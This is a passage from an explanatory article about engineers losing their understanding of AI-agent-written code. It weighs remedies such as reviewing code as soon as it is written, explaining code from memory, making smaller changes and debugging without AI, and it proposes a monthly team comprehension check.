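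A rough calculation can help a team decide what to read. One practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review contrasts a ten-minute fix by someone who understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. Suppose, using invented numbers, that reading a program properly takes three hours and that the chance of a failure like this is 20%. Those three hours of reading would then save an average of 46 minutes, which is 20% of the 3 hours 50 minutes saved if the failure happens.

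In this example, reading the code is worthwhile if an hour of failure does more harm than about four hours of an engineer's time would cost. A late weekly email probably doesn't do that much harm, but a broken payment page does. The calculation favours reading by assuming that the engineer remembers the code, but it also leaves out the benefit of any faults they would notice while reading.

For code like the payment page, at least two people should be able to explain how it works, since one of them may be on holiday when it fails. For most other code, good tests and a quick look at each change are probably enough.

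### Comparing the remedies

Practitioners have proposed many ways to keep or recover understanding, but there is little direct evidence about whether they work.

| Remedy | Best evidence | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code as soon as the agent writes it | Students who reviewed each file understood more than those who didn't | They also knew more about web programming |
| Explaining the code from memory | People who expected a memory test lost very little by relying on a tool | The experiments weren't about code |
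| Making smaller changes | People who used less of the assistant's code found faults in it faster | Nobody varied the size of the changes |
| Repairing faults without AI | Debugging was where AI users fell furthest behind in the Trio trial | Nobody tested the exercise itself |

Maganti's solution was to read the code immediately after the agent wrote it and ask, "how would I have done this differently?" Among Balepur and colleagues' agent users, the seven who accepted edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let edits through by sending another prompt answered 62% correctly. But the first group had also scored higher on the web programming quiz (71% compared with 60%), which may explain much of the difference. Qiao and colleagues found that people who checked their work more often understood it better, but those people chose to check more, so the checking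 itself may not explain their better understanding.

Some practitioners have an agent quiz them about a code change and block the change until they can explain it from memory. The best evidence for this practice comes from outside programming. Oertel and colleagues describe three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, each with 172 people, in which relying on a tool improved immediate performance but worsened results on a surprise memory test. The harm almost disappeared when people knew about the test beforehand, even though they still had to rely on the tool.

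Balepur and Oertel and their colleagues also gave their participants no warning, so both experiments may overstate the loss for engineers who know they will have to explain their code. A team could therefore tell its engineers in advance that whoever writes an important change will explain it to a colleague the next day, without notes.

The engineer should compare the explanation with the code rather than with the assistant's summary. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team look as if it understands its system when it doesn't. An assistant can still help an engineer relearn unfamiliar code. Maganti asked one for quick reminders of what a component did, and detailed walkthroughs when a reminder wasn't enough.

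The evidence is consistent with smaller changes being easier to understand, but none of it tests the idea directly. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' interviewees had started asking for less code at a time, and one practitioner in Tavantzis and colleagues' review never generates more than they can review in a sitting. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, people were slower to find faults when more of their solution came straight from the assistant, or when they had pasted in the task description instead of writing their own prompt. Balepur and colleagues found that agent users with shorter programs understood them better.

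**Repairing without AI.** Five of Oertel and colleagues' participants believed that making mistakes while programming had taught them where to look for faults later. An engineer who fixes a fault without AI regains some of that experience. This takes longer than the other remedies, but it shows whether the team could cope if the agent were unavailable or wrong.

Explaining the code from memory is probably the best of these practices to start with, because it takes five minutes and at least some evidence from controlled experiments supports it. It also shows which code the engineer needs to read again.

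These remedies mostly help one person at a time. To spread understanding through a team, Storey recommends walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that guides people through a system, linking what users need to the design decisions, code, tests and open questions. AI suggests stops on the tour and flags any that may be out of date, but people decide what matters and check that the links are right. The idea is promising, but Storey has so far only demonstrated it.

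### A monthly check

A small team could check whether it still understands its code in about an hour a month. The team would pick a program that has changed recently and whose failure would do real harm, then test someone other than the program's usual maintainer on it.

For the weekly email, that engineer first explains from memory how the program decides who gets a message, including what happens if a recipe has disappeared. A colleague follows along in the code and notes anything wrong or missing. Next, the engineer predicts everything that would change if the site sent the email on Saturdays instead of Sundays, then makes the change in a test copy and compares the results with the prediction. Finally, the colleague plants a fault in the copy, and the engineer has 30 minutes to find and fix it without an AI assistant.

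If the engineer gets stuck, the two of them read the program together, write down any missing reasons and add tests for the cases that surprised them. A different engineer tries the next month. Tavantzis and colleagues advise against using scores like these to judge individuals, because that would give people a reason to hide what they don't know.

Between checks, the team can watch for common signs of cognitive debt. Engineers may avoid changing part of the system, small changes may have effects that nobody predicted, or every question about a program may go to the same person. Instructions to the agent also become longer and vaguer, as Maganti found.

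Engineers should take their own doubts seriously too. In both experiments, people who said they understood their code less well did worse on the tests. Confidence is a less reliable sign. Storey cites research in which people who accepted AI answers uncritically became more confident even when the answers were wrong.
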